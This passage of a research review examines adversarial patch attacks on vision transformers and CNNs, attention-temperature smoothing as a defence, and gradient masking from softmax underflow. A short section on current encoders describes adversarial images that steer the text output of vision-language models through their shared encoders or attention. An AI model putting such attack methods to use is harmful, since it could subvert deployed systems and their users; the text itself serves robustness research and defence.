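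Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to a lower sensitivity to high frequencies, meaning fine patterns such as edges. When they kept only the high-frequency part of a perturbation with a limit of 0.01, ViT-B/16 had 33.4% robust accuracy and the ResNet-50 variant had 3.3%. When they kept only the low-frequency part, ViT-B/16 had 55.8% and the ResNet-50 variant had 59.0%. MLP-Mixer also uses patches and global mixing but had only 6.7% robust accuracy against the high-frequency part, so these features are not enough to produce the advantage. It is unclear whether attention produces it, because the models were also trained differently.

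Shao and colleagues deliberately used public models, each tuned by its own designers, arguing that a common training recipe might suit some architectures better than others. As a result, their comparison mixes the effects of architecture and training.

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained DeiT-small and ResNet-50 for the same number of epochs and to almost the same accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. When adversarial changes to pixel values were limited to 0.001, DeiT-small's accuracy was 22.1% and ResNet-50's was 17.8%. When the limit was 4 brightness steps, a common test size, both models had 0% accuracy.

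After adversarial training, DeiT-small again did better than ResNet-50, with 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack against 26.4%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function DeiT uses, raised ResNet-50 to 35.5% as well, so the whole difference came from a component unrelated to attention.

*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the ranking of ResNets and Swin transformers after adversarial training depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, ResNet-50 had 49.0% robust accuracy and the small transformer Swin-Ti had 44.0%. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at higher resolution, ResNet-50 had 61.0% and Swin-Ti had 71.8%. On the full ImageNet, a base-sized Swin and a wide ResNet were almost level, at 38.6% and 38.1%.

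### What a matched recipe does and does not explain

Differences in training can also change the result of a patch attack. Bai and colleagues tested an attack that pastes up to four patches of texture onto an image, covering at most 10% of it. DeiT-small's robust accuracy was 47.7% and ResNet-50's was 19.7%. But DeiT's training recipe includes three kinds of strong data augmentation, and ResNet-50 had been trained without them. Adding just one of them, CutMix, raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 49.1%, perhaps because the regions CutMix pastes into images resemble a patch attack. All three augmentations together gave 48.6%, and the best combination gave 52.4%.

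This removes a supposed advantage of transformers but not the disadvantage that Gu and colleagues found, because they had already trained their ResNets with DeiT's recipe. It also does not show that attention is harmless, because the texture attack chooses patches from a fixed collection without using the network's gradients, so it cannot search directly for pixels that move a key towards the queries.

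DeiT kept much of its advantage on natural corruptions when the training was matched. The next table shows the corruption errors that Bai and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Model and training | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found for it | 52.3 |
| DeiT-small | 48.0 |

DeiT-small leads by 7.6 points when both models use DeiT's training recipe, but by only 4.3 when ResNet-50 uses the one that works best for it. A recipe designed for DeiT can therefore put a ResNet at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues used such a recipe, so the gap they found on corrupted patches may be somewhat too large.

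Bai and colleagues also tried to transfer robustness between the two models by distillation, training each as a student of the other. The student's architecture affected robustness more than the teacher's predictions did. A ResNet-50 student of DeiT-small had a corruption error of 54.2, still well above its teacher's, while a DeiT-small student of ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3, lower than its teacher's 55.6.

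They conclude that the self-attention-like architecture is responsible. The evidence supports attributing the result to the architecture as a whole, but not to attention specifically, since DeiT and ResNet also differ in their tokens, normalisation and activation function. MLP-Mixer would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

### Pretraining and differences between vision transformers

Models with the same attention formula can differ greatly in robustness. ViT-B and DeiT-B, for example, have the same architecture but fared very differently under the same patch attack.

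In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues found an even wider range among four base-sized models. They fine-tuned each model to decide whether a picture showed a person, keeping its first eight layers fixed, and then optimised a patch to hide people from it. The attack success rates were:

| Pretrained model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Google ViT, ImageNet-21k version | 40.04% |
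| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
| Google ViT, ImageNet-1k version | 66.40% |
| DINO | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied pretraining data make a model more resilient. The two Google models are weak evidence for this, because Google pretrained both on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images, and then trained one further on ImageNet-1k. DINO and DINOv3 learned without labels, so they differ from the Google models in more than the amount of data.

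The experiment also provides little evidence about small adversarial patches, because its patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide much of a person. The success rate counts every person the model missed, including those it would have missed without a patch. In one set of results, the DINOv3 model missed 31% of people without any patch, but in another its clean accuracy was 94.2%, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors the patch caused.

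Still, training clearly matters. This is compatible with attention being the cause, because the learned matrices determine how easily a patch can capture attention.

Pretraining does not reliably make a model robust by itself. In tests by Shao and colleagues, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images had a robust accuracy of 8.1%, below the 13.2% of the ResNet-50 variant without this pretraining. But Mo and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary images helps when adversarial training follows. It raised the robust accuracy of vision transformers by about 16 percentage points on average compared with starting from random weights. Pretraining on 14 million images instead of 1.3 million did not help further.

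### Tests on current encoders

Vision transformers are now often used as image encoders in larger systems, so a weakness in one encoder can affect every system built on it. For example, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that changes the text a vision language model produces, using only the gradients of its vision encoder. An attacker could create an adversarial image using a public encoder, then use it against any system that contains that encoder.

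Retraining the encoder is not always practical. *Dithering Defense* (2026) evaluates DINOv2 and PaliGemma, a vision-language model that keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen. Adversarially training that encoder would require retraining the whole model.

Both studies concern changes to the input image and do not isolate the role of attention. *Attention Hijacking* targets attention directly, but in the language model's layers. The attack increases the influence of image tokens on the words of a chosen response and suppresses the influence of the user's text. This result shows that an image can steer a system through attention, but does not show that the vision encoder's attention is the weak point.

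Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They found an internal feature that became active when an adversarial patch appeared. In tests where the patch appeared ten times per attempt, suppressing this feature whenever a detector found a patch raised one model's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without any attack. The feature therefore accounts for some of the damage, but the experiment does not show whether the patch activated it through attention weights or through values.

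### An experiment that would separate the two routes

A direct test would change one route while holding the other fixed. Suppose A and V are a head's attention weights and values for a clean image, and A′ and V′ are those for the same image with an adversarial patch. The attack changes the head's output by

A′V′ − AV = (A′ − A)V + A(V′ − V) + (A′ − A)(V′ − V)

The first term on the right is the effect of the new weights alone, and the second is the effect of the new values alone. The third appears only when both change, and it may well be the largest.

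For example, suppose every token's value supplies 1 unit of evidence for the correct class, and the patch has an attention weight of 0.01. The attack raises that weight to 0.9 and changes the patch's value to −10. With only the new weight, the output is still 1, because all the values are equal. With only the new value, it falls to 0.89. With both, it falls to −8.9. In such a case, neither change has much effect alone, so it would be misleading to attribute the error to just one of them.

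Researchers could measure how much the attacks depend on changes in attention by running DeiT on a patched image while forcing every layer to use the attention weights from the clean image. If most predictions became correct again, those attacks needed the change in attention, but if most stayed wrong, the changed values were enough to cause the errors. The reverse test would keep the clean values and use the attention weights from the patched image.

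Horiba and colleagues cite a related intervention, Dyslexify, which switches off the attention heads in CLIP that carry information about written words to the class token. This makes CLIP more robust to attacks that mislead it with text in the image, and it needs no retraining. But switching off a head removes both its attention weights and its values, so freezing only the attention weights would be more precise.

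Freezing the attention weights after the attack shows how a finished patch works, but not what an attacker could achieve without changing those weights. Testing that would require optimising a new patch while the weights stayed frozen. If DeiT-small's fooling rate then fell from 61.5% to about 31%, the level of MLP-Mixer and ResNet-50, attention would account for most of the difference between the architectures. A rate still near 60% would mean that the difference had another cause. Repeating the test with random noise in place of the adversarial patch would show how much the freezing itself harms the model.

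## Raising the attention temperature: how it works and what it gained

If an adversarial patch works by taking most of the attention weight, a defender could try to make the softmax spread its weight more evenly. Gu and colleagues proposed this in the same paper that compared DeiT with ResNet. Their method, Smoothed Attention, divides every attention score by a temperature T above 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ / T) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ / T)

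Zᵢⱼ is token i's attention score for token j, and αᵢⱼ is the resulting weight. The method adds one hyperparameter, T, and almost no computation. Gu and colleagues describe no retraining, so the network presumably keeps the matrices it learned at T = 1.

Dividing the attention scores by the temperature T has the same effect as dividing every query by T, so it reverses part of the growth that Lovisotto and colleagues measured in the query and key matrices. In ViT-B's first layer, a temperature of 1.3 would lower the largest singular value of the matrices' product from about 61 to about 47, which is still far above its value before training.

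### The argument and its gaps

Gu and colleagues treat each token as a weighted average of the tokens in the layer before, with the attention weights as the weights. When an attacker changes patch k, the weights change from their clean values α* to new values α, and the token moves by

d = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ − Σⱼ α*ᵢⱼ xⱼ

They reason that in a successful attack, αᵢₖ is close to 1 and the other weights are close to 0, so the first sum consists almost entirely of the attacker's token. Raising T returns some weight to the other tokens. They conclude that the smoothed token deviates less from the clean one than the unsmoothed token does.

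The inequality is plausible when one patch receives nearly all the weight, but Gu and colleagues don't prove it, and it can't hold in general. Without an attack, α equals α*, so the deviation is 0 before smoothing. Smoothing changes the weights, so the smoothed token differs from the clean token at T = 1, which their formula uses as the reference. Smoothing therefore increases the deviation for a clean image, and also when an attack barely changes the weights.

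The inequality can also fail under a strong attack. Suppose each token is a single number, and the class token normally gives nearly all its weight to a token with the value 10. An adversarial patch with the value 6 then takes all the weight, while every other token is 0. The output moves from 10 to 6, a deviation of 4. If T is so high that all 197 tokens get almost equal weight, the output is about 16/197, or 0.08, and the deviation is 9.9, because the smoothing removes the useful token's influence along with the patch's.

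The formula also simplifies the network considerably. Both sums contain the same tokens xⱼ, so d measures the change in the weights but not the change in the patch's content. The formula omits the residual connection and the value matrix, which can stretch some differences and shrink others. A smaller deviation in one layer also doesn't guarantee a smaller one in the final class token, because later layers process it further with their own smoothed weights.

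For robustness, it is more useful to compare a clean image with a patched image in the same smoothed network. The smoothed network's departure from the original on clean images is a separate drawback, which clean accuracy roughly measures.

### A worked example, for an attacker and for damage

In a hypothetical example, a query attends to 197 keys, all of which score 0 except the key of an adversarial patch, which scores 10. The patch's attention weight is 0.991 at T = 1, 0.431 at T = 2 and 0.059 at T = 4. An attacker who can increase the patch's score to 20 raises its weight at T = 2 back to 0.991.

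At temperature T, the attacker's key needs T times the lead over the other keys' scores that it needs at T = 1 to get the same weight. To get half the weight against 196 other keys that all have the same score, it needs a lead of 5.3 at T = 1, 6.9 at T = 1.3 and 10.6 at T = 2. The defence therefore depends on whether the attacker can produce the larger lead by changing the pixels of one patch.

Now suppose noise has corrupted a patch and lowered its score to −3. Dividing by T moves both positive and negative scores towards 0, so the corrupted patch gains weight. The table compares the two cases and adds a weaker attacker and a more heavily corrupted image. In every column, all the other tokens score 0.

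| Temperature | Adversarial patch, score 10 | Adversarial patch, score 6 | One corrupted patch, score −3 | 96 corrupted patches, score −3 each, total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.673 | 0.00025 | 0.045 |
| 1.3 | 0.918 | 0.340 | 0.00051 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.093 | 0.0011 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.0024 | 0.310 |

Raising the temperature restrains an attacker, but it also weakens the network's ability to discount corrupted patches. When about half the image is corrupted, the combined share of attention weight on those patches rises from 4.5% at T = 1 to 17.5% at T = 2. A single corrupted patch gets little weight at any of these temperatures, since even an equal share would be only 0.0051.

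This trade-off exists only to the extent that the network gives damaged patches less attention. If noise instead raises a patch's score, smoothing reduces that patch's weight, as it does for an adversarial patch. The example also holds the scores fixed, but in a real network, smoothing in the first layers changes the tokens, and therefore the scores, in all later layers.

### What Gu and colleagues measured

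Gu and colleagues ran DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small at temperatures from 1 to 1.3 and attacked them with adversarial patches. Raising the temperature lowered the fooling rate, and they write that it rarely reduced clean accuracy. They plot these results as curves without stating the numbers. They also report, again without numbers, that smoothing attention made LeViT more robust but improved Swin only slightly.

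The temperatures are low, so the smoothing is mild. In the worked example, a patch that scores 10 still gets 92% of the weight at T = 1.3, but one that scores 6 gets half the weight it had before. If the attacks work by capturing attention, smoothing this mild should mainly stop those that were only just succeeding. The mildness may also explain why clean accuracy held up. Accuracy would probably suffer at much higher temperatures, since Jayasundara and colleagues disabled the detector DETR by spreading its attention evenly.

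Swin's small gain fits the idea that smoothing works by preventing a patch from capturing attention across the whole image, since Swin's windows already make that difficult. But Swin was also harder to fool than DeiT before smoothing, so it had less to gain from any defence.

The improvement is evidence that attention causes the vulnerability, but weaker evidence than the confirmation Gu and colleagues take it to be. Raising the temperature changes every attention weight in the network, including those that determine how far a patch's content spreads. Suppose a patch on the main object normally holds 5% of the class token's weight, and smoothing lowers that to 3%. Changes the attacker makes to the patch's value then do less harm, even if the attack never increased the patch's weight. Smoothing would instead raise the weight of a background patch, which normally gets little, so the same changes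 would do more harm there.

The choice of attack also limits the result. Gu and colleagues describe only their usual attack on the classification loss, with no added term that rewards attention to the patch. The attention term that Lovisotto and colleagues use acts on the scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature would only rescale it by a constant. An attacker who knew T could then aim for a larger lead in those scores. Gu and colleagues also don't say whether they optimised new patches at each temperature. If they reused patches made at T = 1, the smoothed models would look more robust than they are.

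They report no test of corrupted patches at any temperature above 1, so the trade-off in the worked example is a prediction. Testing it would mean repeating the experiment with 32, 96 and 160 corrupted patches at each temperature and checking whether DeiT's lead over ResNet shrinks.

The prediction may not hold for every kind of smoothing. Guo and colleagues trained models to spread attention over more tokens, which lowered the models' error on ImageNet-C, with most of the gain on noise. But their networks learned new keys and queries at the same time, while raising T flattens the attention weights of a network that is already trained.

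Ordinary softmax may not be the best choice for damaged images. *Your Attention Matters* (2025) compared five forms of attention in vision transformers on noisy and corrupted inputs. Softmax attention often had high absolute accuracy but lost more of it under corruption than doubly stochastic attention, which was the most robust of the five. Doubly stochastic attention makes the weights each token receives sum to 1, as well as the weights it gives, so it limits the total weight one patch can collect.

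### Evidence from anomaly detection

The best measurements of how attention spread relates to vulnerability come from a different task, anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal images look like and then flags defects in factory products or tumours in brain scans. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) defined a layer's attention degree as the average number of input tokens that each output token attends to. They sorted brain scans into five groups by the attention degree of the last layer and attacked the detector with faint changes to the whole image. The detector lost less accuracy in locating tumours in the groups with a higher attention degree.

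The same trend appeared in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, and adversarial training itself raised the attention degree. However, the groups contain different scans, so the spread of attention may not be what protected the detector. A large or obvious tumour might both spread the attention and be harder to hide.

Nafez and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They ask how large a change δ to the input an attacker needs to move the output of an attention layer by a desired amount, and derive

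‖δ‖ ≤ λ ‖U‖

Here U combines the desired change with the effect of the attack on the attention weights, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the pseudo-inverse of the attention table (a substitute for the inverse that exists even when the inverse doesn't). If every token attends only to itself, λ is 1. They expect λ to be larger for other tables, and conclude that the attacker needs a larger change when attention is less localised.

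This doesn't establish the conclusion, because the inequality gives an upper limit on the change and a proof of robustness would need a lower limit. λ also doesn't rise steadily as attention spreads out. When all the weights are exactly equal, the table is its own pseudo-inverse and λ is again 1.

A higher temperature should help somewhat against a single adversarial patch for a simpler reason. If the attention weights stay fixed, an attacker who wants to move the output by a given amount must change the patch's value by 197 times that amount when the patch has a weight of 1/197, but only by about the same amount when it has a weight of 0.99.

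Nafez and colleagues tested an intervention, which is better evidence than the correlation. They trained detectors with a penalty equal to 1 divided by the sum of the small attention weights, meaning those no larger than an equal share (1/256). Raising the small weights lowers the penalty and takes weight from the large ones. The table shows detection scores for adversarially trained models with and without the penalty. The score is the percentage chance that the detector ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so guessing would score 50.

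| Dataset | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | Attacked, no penalty | Attacked, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD (industrial) | 89.3 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| VisA (industrial) | 90.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| BTAD (industrial) | 88.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| BraTS2021 (brain scans) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 |

The penalty raised scores under attack by 8 to 11 points and lowered scores on clean images by 1 to 3 points. A penalty five times as strong reduced the MVTec AD scores to 80.1 on clean images and 64.1 under attack. Sparse attention, in which each token can attend only to some of the others, instead lowered the MVTec AD score under attack to 51.7, and adding the penalty brought it back to 63.0.

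Spreading the attention helped little without adversarial training. When Nafez and colleagues trained the same system on clean images only, its scores under attack were between 10.7 and 16.3 on the four datasets, so the attack had reversed most of the detector's rankings. Smoothed Attention may have the same weakness, because it also changes the spread of attention in a network that has never trained on attacked images. However, Nafez and colleagues tested an attack that changes every pixel by at most 8 steps, while an adversarial patch changes a few pixels by any amount.

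### Sharp attention and shared attention

An analysis of the softmax gives a reason to doubt that more spread is always safer. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, calculated how strongly a small change in one query's attention scores can change its attention weights. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights, this sensitivity is at most

p₁ (1 − p₁ + p₂)

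On a large vision transformer, the bound was within about 3.5% of the true value on average. It is 0 when one token has all the weight, almost 0 when many tokens share the weight equally, and at its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens hold half each.

In the worked example, the bound is 0.009 at T = 1, where the adversarial patch has nearly all the weight, and 0.246 at T = 2. Dividing by T = 2 halves the effect of any change in the original scores, so the bound for those changes is 0.123, about 14 times the value at T = 1. At T = 4 the corresponding figure is 0.014. Moderate smoothing can therefore make a captured head more sensitive to further small changes. This doesn't mean the patch could capture the head more easily in the first place, because capturing it takes a large change in the score.

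For a whole attention head, Yudin and colleagues bound the sensitivity of the output to its input tokens by

‖W_V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ m )

P is the table of attention weights, X contains the tokens, W_V is the value matrix, A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by √d, and m is the largest softmax sensitivity of any query. The ‖P‖ term measures how strongly changes in the tokens' content affect the output when the attention weights are fixed. If all 197 tokens put their whole weight on the same patch, ‖P‖ is √197, or about 14. It is 1 if every token spreads its weight evenly or if each attends to a different single token. Sharp attention therefore exposes a head to one patch's content only when the tokens focus on the same patch.

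Yudin and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on softmax sensitivity and found better adversarial robustness on CIFAR and Imagenette. A head can reduce this penalty by either concentrating or spreading its attention, so their result is not evidence for spreading in particular.

Raising the temperature reduces sharpness by flattening each token's attention weights, but it doesn't make different tokens attend to different places. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, separated these two properties in small vision transformers that learned to classify images while copying a pretrained model's attention maps. Strengthening Guo and colleagues' diversification penalty made the tokens attend to more varied places without changing the sharpness of each token's attention.

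This had no detectable effect on how much accuracy the models kept on difficult photographs, artwork, sketches and a new set of ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues found a gain on ImageNet-C with the same penalty, but their models, training and kinds of image were all different, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that improving how attention looks may or may not improve robustness. Neither study tested adversarial patches.

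### Temperatures that a network learns or that change with the data

Training a vision transformer at a higher fixed temperature would probably not have the same effect as raising the temperature after training. Multiplying the query matrix by T exactly cancels the division by T, so the network can still learn attention that is just as sharp. A learned temperature may not keep the attention smooth either, because ordinary training rewards accuracy on clean images and may push the temperature below 1. To keep the attention smooth, designers would have to add a penalty, as Nafez and colleagues did, or include attacked images in training.

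Some networks scale their attention scores more flexibly. RVT, the transformer in which Guo and colleagues had found unstable attention, scales its scores according to the patches' positions, which its designers intended as protection against corruption. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, later adjusted the scaling factors in models that had already been adversarially trained, but they did so to remove gradient masking, which can make a model seem more robust in tests than it is.

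The most developed theory of attention temperature concerns language models and regression. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) analyses models that learn a task from examples in their input, using a simplified softmax. It derives the temperature that minimises error when the spread of the inputs or the noise in the labels changes, and supports the result with tests on GPT-2 and Llama-2. If the best temperature in vision also depends on how the data have changed, a temperature chosen to resist adversarial patches may be wrong for blur or noise.

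### The other softmax

Changing the attention temperature changes how tokens mix inside the network, so it can change the predicted class. A classifier's final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, also has a temperature that divides those scores. Raising this second temperature in a trained network makes the probabilities more even but leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong prediction.

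Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, used the final temperature only during training and set it back to 1 for all tests. The table shows some of their accuracy results, in percent, for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. PGD is projected gradient descent with 20 steps on the ordinary classification loss, and C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Both attacks could change every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

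| Training temperature | Clean | Common corruptions | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 0 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 98.1 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 31.9 |
| 50 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 97.8 | 39.5 |

A model trained at a temperature of 10 is robust to PGD, against which the ordinary model is defenceless, but C&W lowers its accuracy to 31.9%, almost exactly as far as it lowers the ordinary model's. Robustness should be judged by the strongest attack, so the PGD score greatly overstates the improvement. Xuan and colleagues explain that these models don't tend towards any particular wrong class, which leaves an untargeted attack without a clear direction. They acknowledge that the models are not robust against attacks that target one chosen class.

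They found a smaller benefit when they combined a high final temperature with adversarial training. Raising the temperature from 1 to 50 increased a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 48.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.8%. They call this experiment preliminary and report results only for PGD, which had been misleading in the main test.

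## Why a temperature change can look more robust than it is

A model can pass a robustness test because it is robust or because the attack failed to find inputs that fool it. A common cause of such failures is gradient masking, in which the gradients an attacker computes are missing, wrong or otherwise useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that circumvented thirteen later defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence.

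Changing the attention temperature changes the gradients of every softmax in the network, so an attack can become stronger or weaker even if the model's weaknesses stay the same.

### How a softmax can hide a weakness

Software usually subtracts the highest score from all the scores before computing a softmax. The top token's exponential is then exactly 1, and every other token's is e raised to minus its gap from the top. If the gap is large enough, the exponential is too small to store and becomes exactly 0, which is called underflow. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put the threshold at a gap of about 16.6 for 16-bit numbers, 103.3 for 32-bit numbers and 744.4 for 64-bit numbers.

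When the gap between the top two scores exceeds the threshold, the top token has a weight of exactly 1 and all the others have 0. The gradient of any weight with respect to any score is then 0, so it gives the attacker no sign that a large enough rise in another token's score would move all the attention to that token.

Underflow in attention also occurs without an attacker. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes it in transformers that subtract a penalty from each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens. At long distances the exponentials underflow, and the affected heads can no longer use the distant tokens.

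To see what the temperature does, suppose one token has a score of 20 and the other 196, including an attacker's patch, have scores of 0. The table shows the patch's attention weight, its gradient with respect to the patch's score, and its value after the attacker raises that score by 30.

| Temperature | Weight at the start | Gradient | Weight after raising the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (underflow in 32-bit) | 0 | 1.00 |
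| 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.0029 | 0.0007 | 0.84 |

At T = 4 the gradient is about 350,000 times as large as at T = 1, although the patch ends up with less weight. Smoothing attention with a higher temperature therefore limits how much weight the patch can gain, but makes that gain easier for a gradient-based attack to find. Sharpening attention with a lower temperature removes the gradient such an attack would follow, even though the model is still vulnerable.

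Underflow harms an attack more in the network's final softmax than inside attention. Yu and Xu (2023) studied the final softmax in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. If the gap between the top two class scores passes the threshold, the computed gradient of the classification loss is 0, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Inside attention, the gradient can still flow through the top token's value and through the residual connections. The attack continues, but without accounting for its effect on the attention weights.

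Yu and Xu also note that underflow cannot explain every case, because rounding causes errors at smaller gaps. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a computer stores 1 + e⁻²⁰ as exactly 1.

More precise arithmetic would probably help less inside attention than at the output. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a tiny gradient at the output still works as long as it isn't 0. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, inside attention, the gradient through the values is usually much larger than the gradient through the weights, so the larger gradient would usually determine the sign even with perfect precision.

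### Sharper and smoother attention under the same attack

Jain and Dutta conjecture that the softmax in every attention block makes vision transformers inherently prone to gradient masking. They measured the gap between the top two attention scores in a normally trained ViT-B/16, using images from 100 ImageNet classes. The gaps in their plots reach about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. They don't state which number format they used, but with 32-bit numbers the softmax would underflow for some images in the sixth and twelfth blocks and not in the first.

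They then multiplied the attention scores in every block of an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 by the same factor λ, which is 1/T. They attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD (PGD-100), changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The table gives accuracies in percent. The fifth column, calculated from the two before it, is the approximate share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

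| λ | T | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | CIFAR-10, share surviving | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 85.71 | 66.78 | 77.9 | 61.03 | 31.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 87.43 | 61.10 | 69.9 | 62.47 | 30.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 87.22 | 60.87 | 69.8 | 62.04 | 28.12 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 87.01 | 59.43 | 68.3 | 61.79 | 28.01 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 86.79 | 60.14 | 69.3 | 61.42 | 27.76 |
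| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 86.23 | 60.23 | 69.8 | 61.13 | 28.45 |

They think large attention scores hide weaknesses that the attack can find when the scores are smaller. Sharpening the attention with λ = 10 made the CIFAR-10 model less accurate on clean images but apparently 5.7 points more robust. Multiplying a trained network's attention scores by 10 seems unlikely to make it truly more robust, so masking is the more plausible explanation. A gradient-free attack on the sharpened model could have confirmed this, but they report only PGD results for it.

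The evidence from smoothing is weaker. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.7 points at λ = 0.01 but rose again with further smoothing. At λ = 0.0001, robust accuracy was 0.9 points below the original and clean accuracy 1.2 points below, so the attack fooled almost the same share of correctly classified images as before. The effect on CIFAR-100 was more consistent, with robust accuracy 1.6 to 2.3 points lower at all four smoother settings.

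At λ = 0.0001, even a gap of 1,000 between the top two attention scores shrinks to 0.1, so the top token gets only about 11% more weight than the next one. Every head then computes something close to a plain average of all the tokens. The model still classified 86.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.4% originally, so its accuracy on them hardly depended on giving some tokens more weight than others.

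One possible reason is that its attention was already spread out, leaving little underflow to remove. Nafez and colleagues found that adversarial training spreads attention in their anomaly detectors, and Jain and Dutta found their large gaps in a normally trained model. Or the attention may have been sharp but unimportant for recognising such small images. In either case, we can infer little from this model about a network that depends heavily on which tokens it attends to.

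### Learning the scaling factors

A single λ for the whole network may not suit every block, so Jain and Dutta developed the Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS) attack, which learns a separate factor for each one. It starts with a random change to the factors, then takes ten gradient steps on clean training images. Each step adjusts the factors to increase the distance between the features of the original and rescaled networks, summed over the blocks. The factors must stay between 0.0000001 and 1, so the method can smooth attention but not sharpen it. An ordinary attack then runs on the rescaled network.

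This lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-100 from 61.10% to 58.01%, while clean accuracy fell only from 87.43% to 87.31%. Running PGD on the original network for 1,000 steps did not close the gap. Accuracy under GAMA, a stronger attack that avoids the final softmax, fell from 59.78% to 57.61%. On CIFAR-100 and on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy under the same two attacks fell by between 2.4 and 3.6 points.

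The rescaled network is a different function from the original. Jain and Dutta, in *Supplementary*, explain that the attacker receives a network whose scaling factors are already fixed. An image that fools this network might not fool the original, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that the original was less robust than it seemed. The search for the factors makes this problem worse because it looks for those that change the network's features most. Yu and Xu's rescaling of the class scores for an attack on the final softmax doesn't have this problem, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which class scores highest.

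Athalye and colleagues had already developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which gets more useful gradients without changing the model under attack. It computes the prediction with the true network and uses an easier function only for the gradient. For attention, the attacker could compute predictions at the original temperature and gradients at a higher one. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the prediction and the gradient, as AAS does, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another was many times less effective. Jain and Dutta report neither a BPDA attack nor the simpler check of running the original network on the images that fooled the rescaled one.

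There is better evidence that PGD overestimated robustness. In a separate comparison, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 had 59.12% accuracy under PGD-100 but only 53.14% under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so its PGD score was about 6 points too high. Jain and Dutta also found that 20-step PGD could not reduce this kind of model's accuracy to 0%, even when the attack could change each pixel by 100 brightness steps. Athalye and colleagues treat failure under very large changes as a warning sign of gradient masking. These results don't show that underflow in attention is the cause, though. Repeating PGD with 64-bit numbers would test that directly, because much smaller values could be represented before underflowing to zero, while the network would stay essentially the same.

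### Training with the learned factors

Jain and Dutta also built the scaling into adversarial training. Every few epochs, they update the scaling factors instead of the network's weights. The other epochs use ordinary adversarial training with the new factors. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions for clean and attacked images.

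| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | PGD-100 with AAS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.14 | 59.12 | 54.24 | 53.14 |
| PGD with scaling | 85.32 | 58.12 | 57.78 | 56.61 |
| TRADES | 86.31 | 60.12 | 55.49 | 54.03 |
| TRADES with scaling | 87.46 | 59.01 | 58.03 | 57.34 |

The new training raises the PGD-trained model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.14% to 56.61%. Testing with PGD-100 alone would not show this improvement, because accuracy under that attack falls slightly, from 59.12% to 58.12%. The gap between the two attacks shrinks from 6.0 points to 1.5, as expected if the new model masks its gradients less.

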